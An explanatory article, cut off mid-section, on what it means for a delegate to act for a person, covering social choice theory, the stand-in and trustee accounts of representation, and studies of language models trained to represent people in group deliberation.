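# Representation in Collective Decision-Making: What It Means for a Delegate to Act for a Person

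## Group decisions, preferences and delegates

Representation in collective decision-making is the practice of taking part in a group's choice through someone or something else. Shareholders send proxies to annual meetings, and towns elect members of parliament. More recently, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained language models to write what particular people would have written in a group discussion. The *principal* is the person with a stake in the decision, and the *delegate* is the person or thing that takes part on the principal's behalf. Political theorists often reserve the word "delegate" for someone bound by instructions. In the wider sense used here, a delegate may be an *instructed delegate*, who must follow the principal's stated wishes, or a *trustee*, who uses their own judgement about what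 is good for the principal.

How well a delegate acts for someone depends partly on how the group decides. Social choice theory is the formal study of how groups decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cluster of models of how individual votes, preferences and judgements combine into collective ones. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in eighteenth-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern framework in 1951.

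### Outcomes, preferences and mechanisms

Suppose five people own a building together and must set next year's repair budget at a whole number from 0 to 10, in thousands of euros. Each of the eleven figures is a possible *outcome*. Amara would most like 2, Bruno 3, Chen 5, Dora 8 and Emil 10. Each member of the group ranks all eleven outcomes, possibly with ties. The *preference profile* is the list of these rankings, one for each member.

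In the standard framework, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out, each ranking must be complete (the member can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (a member who prefers 3 to 5 and 5 to 8 also prefers 3 to 8). The profile doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. A budget of 10 might ruin Amara while Emil would hardly mind a 5, but their rankings would not change if the reverse were true. Jarrett and colleagues use a richer description, a *payoff function*, which assigns each member a number for each outcome. These numbers can be used to calculate a member's expected payoff when the result depends partly on chance. Adding different members' payoffs also requires assuming that their units are comparable, and Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless.

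A *social choice function* assigns an outcome to every possible preference profile. Jarrett and colleagues write it as h: Θ → Ω, where Θ is the set of profiles and Ω the set of outcomes. "Take the middle one of the five favourite figures" and "Take whatever Emil likes best" describe two such functions. A social choice function is only a table of inputs and outputs, so it doesn't include ballots or speeches.

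The ballots and speeches are part of the *mechanism*, the procedure that turns members' actions into an outcome. Jarrett and colleagues define it as a process that moves the discussion from one state to the next. Each new state depends on the current state, what everyone has just done, and perhaps chance. The outcome is the state at which the process stops. A mechanism *implements* a social choice function when the members' behaviour in it leads to the outcome that the function assigns to their preferences.

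Different mechanisms can implement the same function. The five owners could each write their favourite figure on a slip of paper and adopt the middle one. Or they could start at 0 and vote repeatedly on raising the budget by one until a motion fails. If everyone votes honestly, and likes figures less the further they lie from their favourite, both procedures end at 5. But a delegate would have to supply one number in the first procedure and cast six votes in the second. In the mechanism that Jarrett and colleagues studied, a delegate would have to write prose. Participants write an opinion on a political question, a language model drafts a consensus statement, and the participants criticise the draft before the model revises it.

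### Majority rule and the majority cycle

When there are only two options, majority rule has a strong claim to be the right method. The option with more votes wins, and equal votes produce a tie. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the two options alike, and responds positively to changes of vote, so that one voter's switch is enough to break a tie.

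With three options, majority voting can fail to produce a winner. Suppose a smaller committee of three is choosing between budgets of 0, 5 and 10 for a new lift. The first member wants to spend as little as possible and ranks them 0, 5, 10. The second would like a modest lift, or failing that an expensive one, and ranks them 5, 10, 0. The third wants the expensive lift but thinks a modest one is worse than none, and ranks them 10, 0, 5. When the committee votes on the options in pairs, two members prefer 0 to 5, two prefer 5 to 10, and two prefer 10 to 0. Every option loses to another, even though each member's own ranking is consistent. Condorcet described this pattern, called a *majority cycle*, in 1785.

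In a cycle, the order of voting decides the result. If the committee votes on 0 against 5 first and then on the winner against 10, it ends with 10. If it starts with 5 against 10, it ends with 0. Even if a delegate reports the principal's ranking faithfully at every stage, the outcome can depend on the order the chair chooses.

How often cycles occur depends on voters' preferences. If every combination of individual rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the number of voters and options grew, and they should occur regularly in large electorates. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports work showing that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

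### Why the middle wins on a line

One such departure is common when the options lie on a scale. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged in a single line, shared by everyone, so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The members do not have to agree on anything else, and their preferences do not have to be symmetrical. For example, Bruno, whose favourite is 3, may prefer 6 to 1 or 1 to 6.

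The five owners' preferences are single-peaked, and Chen's favourite, 5, is the median. It beats any higher figure by at least three votes to two, because Amara, Bruno and Chen all have favourites at or below 5 and a higher figure is further from what each of them wants. It also beats any lower figure, because Chen, Dora and Emil prefer 5. The economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting produces no cycles, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. With an even number, ties can prevent this.

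The lift committee's rankings were not all single-peaked, because its third member liked the middle option less than the options on either side. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of the three options makes all the rankings in a cycle like this one single-peaked. This is because each option is ranked last by someone, including whichever one is placed in the middle.

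### Two impossibility theorems

Arrow asked whether some cleverer method than pairwise voting could always produce a coherent group ranking. He considered *preference aggregation rules*, which assign a group preference, as opposed to a single winner, to each profile, and he set five conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every logically possible profile of complete and transitive rankings.
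- *Ordering*: the resulting group preference is always complete and transitive.
- *Weak Pareto principle*: if every member strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if every member ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, the group preference between x and y is the same in both.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no member whose strict preference for one option over another always becomes the group's, whatever the profile.

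By Arrow's theorem, no preference aggregation rule meets all five conditions when there are two or more people and more than two alternatives. Pairwise majority voting meets four of them but fails the ordering condition, as the lift committee found.

Committees can often do without a full ranking, since all they need is a winner. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, working separately, found a different obstacle there. Their theorem, published in 1973 and 1975, is that no rule for choosing winners from profiles meets all of these conditions:

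- *Universal domain*, as in Arrow's theorem.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no member for whom the winner is always at least as good as every other possible winner.
- *Range*: at least three different options win under some profile or other.
- *Resoluteness*: there is always exactly one winner.
- *Strategy-proofness*: no member can ever bring about an outcome they strictly prefer by submitting a false ranking.

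The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that under any non-dictatorial voting rule with three or more possible winners and no element of chance, a voter can sometimes do better by voting dishonestly. The problem is not limited to ballots on which people rank options. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) derived the result from a theorem about *game forms*, which are games without utilities attached to their outcomes. He showed that only a trivial game form guarantees that, whatever the players' preferences, each has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do.

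A single voter can sometimes change a group's decision by misreporting a ranking. Suppose fifteen voters rank four options, w, x, y and z, and the group chooses by the Borda count, which gives four points for a first place, three for a second and so on. One voter's true ranking is y, x, z, w. If the voter reports it, z wins with 52 points to 51 for x. Submitting x, y, w, z instead raises x to 52 and lowers z to 51, so the voter gets their second choice rather than their third. A delegate strictly bound to report the true ranking would therefore have served this voter worse than one free to misreport it.

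How much this matters in practice is disputed. Manipulating a vote requires knowing a lot about how others will vote, and under some rules the calculation is very hard. In some settings, the problem also disappears if members can have only certain kinds of preferences. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that median voting is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. If Dora, who wants 8, writes 10 on her slip, the median is still 5, and writing anything below 5 can only move the budget further from 8. Had the owners agreed to take the average, writing 10 instead of 8 would have raised the budget from 5.6 to 6, closer to what she wants. So whether a delegate can help a principal by misreporting depends on the mechanism and on the preferences the other members may have.

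### Weighted votes

When one member carries another's vote, the group is using a *weighted vote*. Write vᵢ for the vote of person i (+1 or −1) and wᵢ for that person's weight. The decision is the sign of w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ. Ordinary majority rule is the case in which all the weights are equal. If Amara stays at home and lets Emil vote for her as he sees fit, Emil has a weight of 2. The five votes are now 3, 5, 8, 10 and 10, so the median moves from 5 to 8 and the budget rises by 3,000 euros, away from what Amara wanted.

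Unequal weights violate May's condition that a rule treat voters alike. A defender of delegation can answer that every principal still counts once and that Emil holds two people's votes. This answer is good to the extent that Emil's second vote is in some real sense Amara's. Unequal weights can also be defended in their own right. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that, in a choice between two options, weights proportional to what each person stands to gain or lose produce the greatest total utility.

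### What a delegate makes present

What would make that second vote Amara's? The usual starting point is *The Concept of Representation* (1967), in which the political theorist Hanna Pitkin says that to represent is to "make present again". Celis and Childs (2023), in *Women's Good Political Representation*, quote her fuller wording, in which the thing made present is "nevertheless not present literally or in fact". The definition easily fits proxies, members of parliament and language models because it does not specify what the delegate has to make present, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* calls it underspecified for that reason.

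The gap has practical consequences. Suppose a surveyor reports on the day of the meeting that the roof is failing. The other four owners read the report and keep their figures the same. Amara is on a long flight, and her delegate has only her note, which reads "2". If she had seen the report, she would have wanted 7. Her flat is directly under the roof, so a budget of 9 would serve her best, but she dislikes spending money and would never have chosen that much.

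Three delegates could each truthfully say that they had acted for Amara, yet lead the committee to different budgets. A delegate who represents Amara's *vote* writes 2, and the committee settles on 5. One who represents her *judgement* writes 7, which becomes the median. One who puts her *interests* first writes 9, and the budget comes out at 8.

Two further readings concern Amara's standing in the group more than any particular figure. On the first, the committee lacks her *authority*, the right to decide that she holds as an owner. A delegate makes that authority present by holding an appointment from her that she can withdraw, whichever figure the delegate supports. On the second, the committee lacks her *share of influence*. If nobody votes in her place, four members remain, every figure from 5 to 8 ties with every other in that range, and the side that wants to spend little loses one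 of its two firmest votes. A stranger with similar views would restore the balance, even without having heard of her.

A person can get their way without having influence. Morreau's example is Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Under majority rule he is always on the winning side, because at least one other member agrees with him, even though he leads nobody.

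Pitkin went on to fill part of the gap herself. She wrote that representing means "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive ...". This definition covers both interests and wishes, and it gives clear guidance when the two agree. When they diverge, as they do over Amara's roof, what the delegate should do depends largely on what counts as an interest, and researchers have no agreed definition they could measure. Many political scientists have therefore studied expressed preferences instead of interests.

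Michael Saward makes a more radical objection. He argues that representation begins when a would-be representative makes a claim about a group, and that the claim helps to form what the group wants. If he is right, the group may have no preference profile for a delegate to be faithful to until the delegate has spoken. Thomas Fossen's reply, that people can have preferences before anyone represents them and that being represented can still change those preferences, seems more plausible. Amara, for example, had a view about the budget before she chose a delegate, though a persuasive delegate might have changed it.

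Five accounts of acting for a person fill Pitkin's gap in different ways. A stand-in acts for the principal by producing the outcome that the principal's own participation would have produced. A trustee does so by judging well on the principal's behalf, and an advocate by getting the principal the best result the mechanism allows. An appointee does so by holding a vote that the principal handed over and can take back, and that the appointee may pass on. The fifth account treats representation as a property of the whole assembly, whose members together should reflect the people they decide for, even if no member acts for any particular person.

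## The delegate as stand-in: producing the outcome the person would have produced

Only one of the three delegates who might have taken Amara's place at the budget meeting, the one who wrote 7, produced the budget she would have produced by attending. On the stand-in account, only that delegate acted for her, whatever the merits of the other two.

Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind formally defined this idea in a paper posted in February 2025. The core of their definition is *outcome equivalence*, the condition that the expected value of the results is the same whether the delegate or the principal participates.

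### Behaviours, steps and expected payoffs

In this framework, a *behaviour* is a rule that gives the probability of each action a person might take in each situation they might face. Amara's behaviour covers what she would write after reading the report and what she would write if there were no report. The rule uses probabilities because people are not perfectly consistent, especially when writing prose. The list of all the members' behaviours is a *behaviour profile*, written π.

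The mechanism, written τ, turns behaviours into an outcome one step at a time. In the consensus-writing procedure that Jarrett and colleagues studied, the successive states are the question, the draft statement and the revised statement, which is the outcome. Participants never see one another's opinions or critiques, which all go only to the mediator, the language model that writes the statements.

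One finds an expected payoff by working backwards from the possible outcomes. Suppose the five owners use a mediator of this kind to write a joint letter to the city about traffic. Amara values a letter that mentions noise at 10 and one that doesn't at 4. The draft leaves noise out. She would object with probability 0.8, and the mediator would act on her objection half the time. Objecting is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and keeping quiet is worth 4. Her expected payoff before she decides is therefore 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4.

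The delegate might instead always object, but so clumsily that the mediator acts on the objection only 40% of the time. Amara's position is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4, which is also 6.4. The delegate behaves differently from Amara but is a perfect stand-in under this mechanism, because the letter mentions noise exactly as often as it would if she were there.

### Why an exact copy is not the standard

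A simpler standard would require a "digital clone" that does everything the person would do, with the same probabilities, in every situation. Jarrett and colleagues object that this standard is both too strong and too weak.

Requiring a delegate to match everything the person would do is too strong, because much of what people do makes no difference to the group. If the mediator responds only to the content of a critique, a delegate who spells better than Amara serves her just as well. Jarrett and colleagues divide each action into a relevant part, which the delegate has to match, and an irrelevant part, which it doesn't. They concede that it is seldom obvious which part is which. Judging a delegate by outcomes avoids having to separate the two, since whatever the mechanism ignores has no effect on the payoffs.

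The complaint that copying is too weak concerns decisions that take many steps, in which small errors can add up. A delegate who gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of completing ten steps without an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, pᵗ for t steps of accuracy p, and states that it assumes the same accuracy at every step, independent errors and no corrections. Under these assumptions, the chance of an error-free run drops below half at the 14th step for a delegate who is 95% accurate, and at the 69th for one who is 99% accurate.

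Real delegates can do worse or better than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running total over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not. But some errors don't change the mechanism's outcome. If Bruno's delegate writes 1 instead of 3, the median stays the same. So 60% is the chance that nothing goes wrong, and the chance of the right outcome may be much higher.

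Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weaken the argument further. On the standard analysis, a program that learns by copying an expert may need a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the number of steps, because an early mistake can take it into situations the expert never demonstrated. Foster and colleagues proved that the number need not grow with the steps if the program learns by maximising the probability it assigns to the expert's actions. Their proof requires the total reward to stay within a fixed range, as it does in a group decision that is rewarded only at the end. It also requires that the program be able to learn the expert's behaviour, which cannot be guaranteed for a language model copying a particular person. Jarrett and colleagues trained their own models by this method.

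A clone, or exact copy of the person, makes no errors that could compound, so it always produces the right outcome, as the theorem of Jarrett and colleagues confirms. "Too weak" is therefore a fair complaint about near-copies that match the person closely at each step taken separately, but not about clones.

### Three classes of equivalent delegates

The theorem concerns three sets of behaviour profiles, each defined by comparison with the true profile, π*. Two of the definitions rely on a chosen set of mechanisms, 𝒯, and a chosen set of scores, 𝒬. A score assigns a number to each combination of a state and the members' actions in it.

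- *Identical behaviour*: in every state, the members do the same things with the same probabilities as under π*. These are the clones.
- *Identical one-step effect*: from any starting point, one step of any mechanism in 𝒯, followed by the members' next actions, gives the same average value of any score in 𝒬 as under π*.
- *Identical expected payoff over the whole episode*: running any mechanism in 𝒯 from start to finish gives the same expected final score as under π*, for any score in 𝒬. This is outcome equivalence.

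Proposition 1 is that these classes nest. Every clone has an identical one-step effect, and every profile with an identical one-step effect is outcome equivalent:

Π(π*) ⊆ Π(π*, 𝒯, 𝒬) ⊆ Πᵀ(π*, 𝒯, 𝒬)

Clones do the same things equally often, so every average is the same. Going from one-step effects to whole episodes requires also assuming that averaging a score in 𝒬 over one step of the process always gives another score in 𝒬. Two profiles that agree over the last step then have the same score to average at the step before, so they agree there too, and so on back to the beginning.

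If 𝒯 contains every possible mechanism and 𝒬 every possible score, only clones have an identical one-step effect, because some score depends only on whether a member used a particular word. The outcome-equivalent class can be strictly larger. Jarrett and colleagues prove this with a delegate who says what the principal would have said, but always in one fixed style. Suppose Amara's delegate always writes her critiques in capitals. A score that awards a point for any critique not in capitals averages more than zero for Amara and exactly zero for the delegate, so their one-step effects differ. But the letter to the city and the payoffs are the same.

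This part of the proof assumes that the payoffs at the end of the episode depend only on the outcome, a restriction missing from the definitions. The definitions draw these payoffs from the same set, 𝒬, as the score that detects the delegate, which depends on style. If the final score could also award points for lower-case letters, the delegate who writes in capitals would fail the whole-episode test too, and the strict result would not hold. The assumption is natural for group decisions, though it leaves out people who care how a delegate spoke on their behalf.

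The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which AI programs learn by trial and error to earn rewards. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a program's internal model of its surroundings is good enough to plan with if it gives the same results as the real surroundings for a chosen set of plans and scores. As that set grows, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect one is left. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) showed that a whole-episode version of the test can accept many models even when it covers every plan, because a model may be wrong about irrelevant things such as the background of an image. Jarrett and colleagues reversed the roles, using a set of mechanisms to judge the members' behaviour.

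For delegates who fall short of equivalence, they define a measure called "representativity":

Representativity(π*, π̃) = the largest value, over all τ in 𝒯 and Q in 𝒬, of L(expected Q under π*, expected Q under π̃)

Here π̃ is the profile with the delegate in it, and L is any measure of how far apart two lists of payoffs are. The name "representativity" is misleading because the formula measures discrepancy, so a perfect stand-in scores 0 and a higher score means a worse representative. The score is the largest discrepancy across the mechanisms and payoffs considered, so it reflects the delegate's worst result.

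The lists contain one payoff for each member, so the definition also protects the rest of the group. Suppose Chen, whose favourite budget is 5, likes 3 and 7 equally. A delegate who moves the budget from 3 to 7 leaves Chen equally well off but fails the test, because Amara and Bruno lose and Dora and Emil gain.

### Votes that change nothing

Four owners vote Yes to repainting the stairwell. Emil wants it repainted too, but his delegate votes No. The motion passes four to one instead of five to none, and everyone's payoff is the same as if Emil had come. By the standard of outcome equivalence under majority rule, the delegate is a perfect stand-in despite doing the opposite of what Emil wanted. The same can happen in the budget meeting. With the other slips at 2, 3, 5 and 8, the budget is 5 if the delegate writes any number from 5 upwards for Emil.

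Uncertainty about the other votes helps a little, since the definition compares expected payoffs. If each of the other four owners votes Yes with a probability of 50%, they split evenly 37.5% of the time, and the delegate's disloyal vote then decides the outcome. If each votes Yes with a probability of 90%, they split evenly less than 5% of the time. So the disloyalty lowers Emil's expected payoff least in groups that mostly agree, and in a large electorate one vote rarely decides the outcome.

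Causation raises a similar puzzle. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference, yet the voters surely elected the winner. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) address this by defining a vote's *degree of responsibility* for a result as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make that vote decisive. In an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch first, so each vote has a degree of 1/6, whereas in a 6–5 win each winning vote has a degree of 1.

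If Emil had voted Yes himself, two of his neighbours would have had to switch before his vote decided the result, so Chockler and Halpern's measure would give his vote a degree of responsibility of 1/3. His delegate's No has a degree of 0 because it did nothing to bring about the Yes. The two votes therefore get different values even though the payoffs are identical.

Jarrett and colleagues have their own remedy, since their definition requires equal payoffs under every mechanism in 𝒯, and 𝒯 can contain more than majority rule. If it also contains a rule that repainting needs unanimous consent, Emil's delegate blocks the work by voting No and so fails the test. Another rule that 𝒯 could contain draws one ballot at random and follows it. Under this rule, the delegate's No cuts the chance of repainting from 100% to 80%, and a disloyal vote lowers Emil's expected payoff however the others vote.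 𝒯 can also cover changes in the other owners' votes, since a procedure that replaces their ballots is itself a mechanism.

This answers the objection, but every mechanism added to 𝒯 makes the test stricter. Suppose 𝒯 included a rule that set the budget at 10 if anyone wrote in capitals and at 0 otherwise. Style would then affect the outcome, and the delegate who writes in capitals would fail the test. If 𝒯 contained every such rule, hardly anything but an exact copy could pass, and the complaint that cloning is too strong would also apply to outcome equivalence.

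The definition leaves the choice of 𝒯 open. If 𝒯 is the set of procedures that the group uses or might adopt, which is the obvious choice, then whether Emil's delegate acted for him last Tuesday depends on whether his neighbours might one day switch to drawing ballots at random. That seems irrelevant to what the delegate did. The remedy makes more sense when Emil is choosing a delegate and nobody yet knows which votes will be close or which procedure the group will use.

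In practice, a delegate can match the result of a vote far more closely than it matches individual ballots. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had language models vote in place of real people, including residents of Aarau, Switzerland, who were choosing local projects for the city to fund. They scored agreement by comparing the options in pairs. In Aarau's actual vote, the models' ballots agreed with the residents' only about 6% of the time on average, compared with about 28% in a survey held beforehand. Yet the winning projects agreed about 70% of the time under two counting rules designed to represent voters proportionally, so comparing only the winners would have hidden most of the mismatch.

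### What equal expected payoffs can hide

An expected payoff is an average, so it doesn't measure risk. Let Chen's payoff be minus the distance between the budget and 5. A delegate who always brings about a budget of 3 gives Chen a payoff of −2. A delegate who brings about either 5 or 1, with equal probability, gives Chen the same payoff on average. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) studied this weakness in the planning models from which outcome equivalence is derived, in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the true return from a choice is spread evenly between −2 and 2, while the model always predicts exactly 0. The averages match, but someone who dislikes risk has a reason to avoid the choice in reality and none in the model. They proved that models matched on averages are guaranteed to give the right plan only to people who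 judge prospects by their averages.

Economists usually reply by constructing the payoffs to reflect the person's attitude to risk, so that equal expected payoffs do mean the person has no reason to prefer either prospect. This works only if somebody has constructed the payoffs that way. Otherwise, one can enlarge 𝒬 to include every possible payoff function on outcomes. If the expected values agree for all of them, each outcome must have the same probability with the delegate as with the principal. Amara's clumsy delegate would still pass this test, since the letter mentions noise 40% of the time either way, but Chen's coin-tosser would fail it.

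No way of assigning payoffs to outcomes captures what people want from representation apart from results. Emil may have wanted his Yes in the minutes even though he knew it would change nothing. And an impostor who slipped into the budget meeting and wrote 7 would count as Amara's stand-in, although she had never appointed anyone. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to simulations of people, including those of Jarrett and colleagues, that the people simulated cannot see, sanction or correct what speaks in their name.

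Outcome equivalence also rules out improving on the result the person would have produced. If Amara would have misread the surveyor's report, a faithful stand-in has to reproduce the consequences of her mistake. An advocate may deliberately depart from her behaviour to get her a better result, but a stand-in who does so fails the test, as does one who gets her a worse result.

### The consensus-writing experiment

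Jarrett and colleagues then asked whether language models could come close to this standard. Although the paper was posted in 2025, they presented the work in 2023 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the models they used are now several generations old.

Jarrett and colleagues used records from an earlier study in which groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom debated political questions through the mediator. The records covered 1,662 episodes and 2,290 participants. The team trained its models on 1,332 episodes and kept the other 330 for testing, and no person or question appeared in both sets.

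The digital representatives were versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They wrote only the critiques. The opinions came from the real participants, so the draft already reflected what those people had said. For each participant, a model received the question, the person's opinion, the draft, and what the same person had written about other questions. Jarrett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to predict the critiques that people had written. A person's writing on other questions was much more useful than a demographic profile.

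One test question concerned a wealth tax. The real participant accepted some tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. In that person's place, the smaller fine-tuned model wrote that it agreed with the draft and that it captured the nuances well. The larger fine-tuned model also agreed, but repeated the warning about people leaving. Without fine-tuning, the larger model doubted that such a tax would help at all.

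To test the outcomes, Jarrett and colleagues ran the mediator again, replacing either one participant's critique or everyone's with critiques written by models. Other models then judged the revised statements. One predicted how strongly each replaced participant would agree with the new statement. By this measure, critiques from models without fine-tuning led to significantly worse statements, while those from fine-tuned models led to statements that were little or no worse. PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, compared each new statement with the one produced from the human critiques. When models replaced the whole group, the 30-billion-parameter fine-tuned model did notably better than the others.

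When a model replaced only one person, the choice of model made little difference to PaLM 2's evaluation. Even the 1-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning came within 13% of the ceiling, compared with 30% when it replaced everyone. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because of the mediator, which they found tends to disregard outlying critiques. As with Emil's delegate, a bad representative scores fairly well because the mechanism disregards its input, so the condition in which everyone is replaced is more informative.

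Jarrett and colleagues measured something much narrower than they had defined. Their formula takes the worst case over a set of mechanisms and counts every member's payoff. Their experiment used one mechanism and one payoff model, and averaged the differences over the replaced participants only. If those differences kept their plus and minus signs, gains for some people could have cancelled losses for others. Errors also had little chance to compound, because the models acted at a single step. No participant read the statements produced from the substituted critiques, though Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the firmest basis for calling anything representative. In real use, people would also decide how much to tell their representatives, a choice that Chen, Huang and Luo (2025) model as a game in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*.

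A more demanding test of outcomes came in September 2026 with Shao's *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. Shao took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule, replaced every member with a language-model agent that started from that member's first answer, and let the agents hold the whole discussion. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human discussions ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent discussions, or 96% when the model reasoned before answering.

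Much of the excess agreement came from the discussion itself, at least when the model answered without reasoning first. In that mode, the rate of full agreement was 31% when the agents could not see one another's messages and 87% when they could. Agreement also did not mean that the answer was right. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with ordinary words, the reasoning agents still agreed almost every time, and 74% of their groups agreed on a wrong answer.

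Here the agents started with the same answers as the people but still reached a different outcome, which supports judging stand-ins by what happens in the group as well as by their separate answers. The result is weaker evidence about delegates trained on a person's own writing, because Shao's agents knew only each person's first answer. The puzzle also has a correct solution, unlike most political questions.

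Jarrett and colleagues trained such models for simulation, so that designers can test a new mechanism cheaply before people use it. They do not propose to seat the models on real committees, and they insist that the final evaluation must involve real people. They warn against using the models as substitutes for human accountability, and point out that the training did not reward factual accuracy and carried over the biases of the people imitated. Simulation is also the use that outcome equivalence fits best. Someone testing a mediator wants to know what statement a group would produce. Since nobody's vote is at stake, it doesn't matter for that purpose that nobody appointed the stand-ins.

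## The delegate as trustee: judging well on the person's behalf

A trustee, unlike a stand-in, does not have to reproduce Amara's mistakes. If she would have misread the surveyor's report and written 2, a trustee who understood the report would write 7, because that is the figure she would have wanted if she had understood it too. On the trustee account, the trustee acts for her better than the stand-in does.

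Pitkin used a similar case to argue that a delegate should not simply imitate the person represented. Someone attends a financial conference for Jones, who is bad with figures. Jones himself would have given up on the numbers and probably decided wrongly, but nobody sends a delegate to do the same.

The strongest case for trustees starts from people's reasons for wanting things. Amara wanted a dry flat at a modest cost, and 2 was her guess at how to get it. A delegate who sticks to that guess after learning it is wrong defeats her purpose. So the delegate should do what Amara would want if she knew more and had more time to think. The delegate needs to understand what follows from her values better than she does, but doesn't need better values than hers.

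The standard also limits how far a trustee can go. Amara's trustee should stop at 7, because even a well-informed Amara would not choose 9. Some versions go further, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition" (2004), which covers the values people would hold if they were also more rational. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares this idea with trusteeship. The more a trustee idealises the principal, the harder the result is to check.

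### Burke and the dispute over instructions

The classic defence of trustees is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given on 3 November 1774, just after the city had elected him to parliament. Bristol's other new member had told the voters that their instructions should bind him. Burke disagreed. He said that a representative should give great weight to the voters' wishes and put their interests before his own, but that he also owes them his judgement, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

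Burke's main argument against binding instructions was that they settle a member of parliament's vote before the member has heard the evidence and the arguments. The people who settle it may be three hundred miles from the debate. He conceded that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail, so his case depends on political questions having better and worse answers. Pitkin reads him as treating interest as objective and impersonal.

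Burke separately claimed that parliament is an assembly of "one nation, with one interest, that of the whole", so Bristol's member should not promote Bristol's interest when it conflicts with the nation's. This principle would not help Amara, because her delegate could read the report carefully and then vote for whatever suits the other four owners.

Burke acted on his principles, and it hurt him politically. He opposed his constituents on trade with Ireland, among other matters, and had so little chance of winning in 1780 that he withdrew from the poll and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham.

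Pitkin called this dispute the mandate–independence controversy and pointed out that most positions lie between the extremes. For example, a representative might do what the voters would probably want until they send instructions, or might use independent judgement except where a campaign promise applies. She thought both sides were right about what representation means. The representative must really act, but the represented must in some sense act through the representative. The responsiveness her definition requires is therefore looser than obedience. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she asks only that the principal's wishes be "potentially there and potentially relevant".

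### Three distinctions in one

The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argued in 2009 that "trustee or delegate" merges three distinctions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they concern:

- *Aims*: whether the representative pursues the good of everyone or of one part.
- *Source of judgement*: whether the representative relies on their own judgement or on someone else's, such as the voters'.
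- *Responsiveness*: how far the prospect of sanctions, usually losing the next election, affects what the representative does.

Representatives can differ in whose good they pursue, whose judgement they rely on and whether they respond to the threat of losing their seat. Treating each difference as a choice between two options gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types. Burke's ideal member pursues the good of the whole nation, relies on his own judgement and ignores the threat of losing his seat. The traditional instructed delegate is the opposite on all three counts. The other six types are mixtures.

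One mixture is an instructed trustee. For example, the voters of a mining district might decide that the country would be better off without coal, and instruct their representative to vote to close the mines. If the representative obeys despite having doubts, the vote is meant to serve the national good, as Burke demanded, but it follows the voters' judgement. Amara's trustee is a different mixture, using independent judgement but pursuing only her good.

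Once the distinctions are drawn, the argument from knowledge supports less than Burke wanted. It gives a delegate who knows more a reason to use that knowledge, but no reason to serve the good of anyone other than the principal or to ignore the principal's objections.

Political theorists disagree about whether it is useful to distinguish eight types of representative. In *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*, Mansbridge (2011) proposed replacing the idea of a trustee with a "selection model", in which voters choose representatives who rely mostly on their own judgement and respond little to sanctions. The model works when those representatives already want what the voters want. In *The Concepts of Representation*, Rehfeld (2011) replied that the disagreement was mainly conceptual, and that a lack of real examples of some types was not in itself an objection.

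### When one good judge beats a majority

If questions have right answers, one can calculate how much good judgement is worth. Condorcet did so in 1785 with what is now called the jury theorem, the simplest of the results in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. It makes these assumptions:

- The group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct.
- Each voter has the same probability, p, of choosing correctly, and p is greater than one half.
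- The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely.

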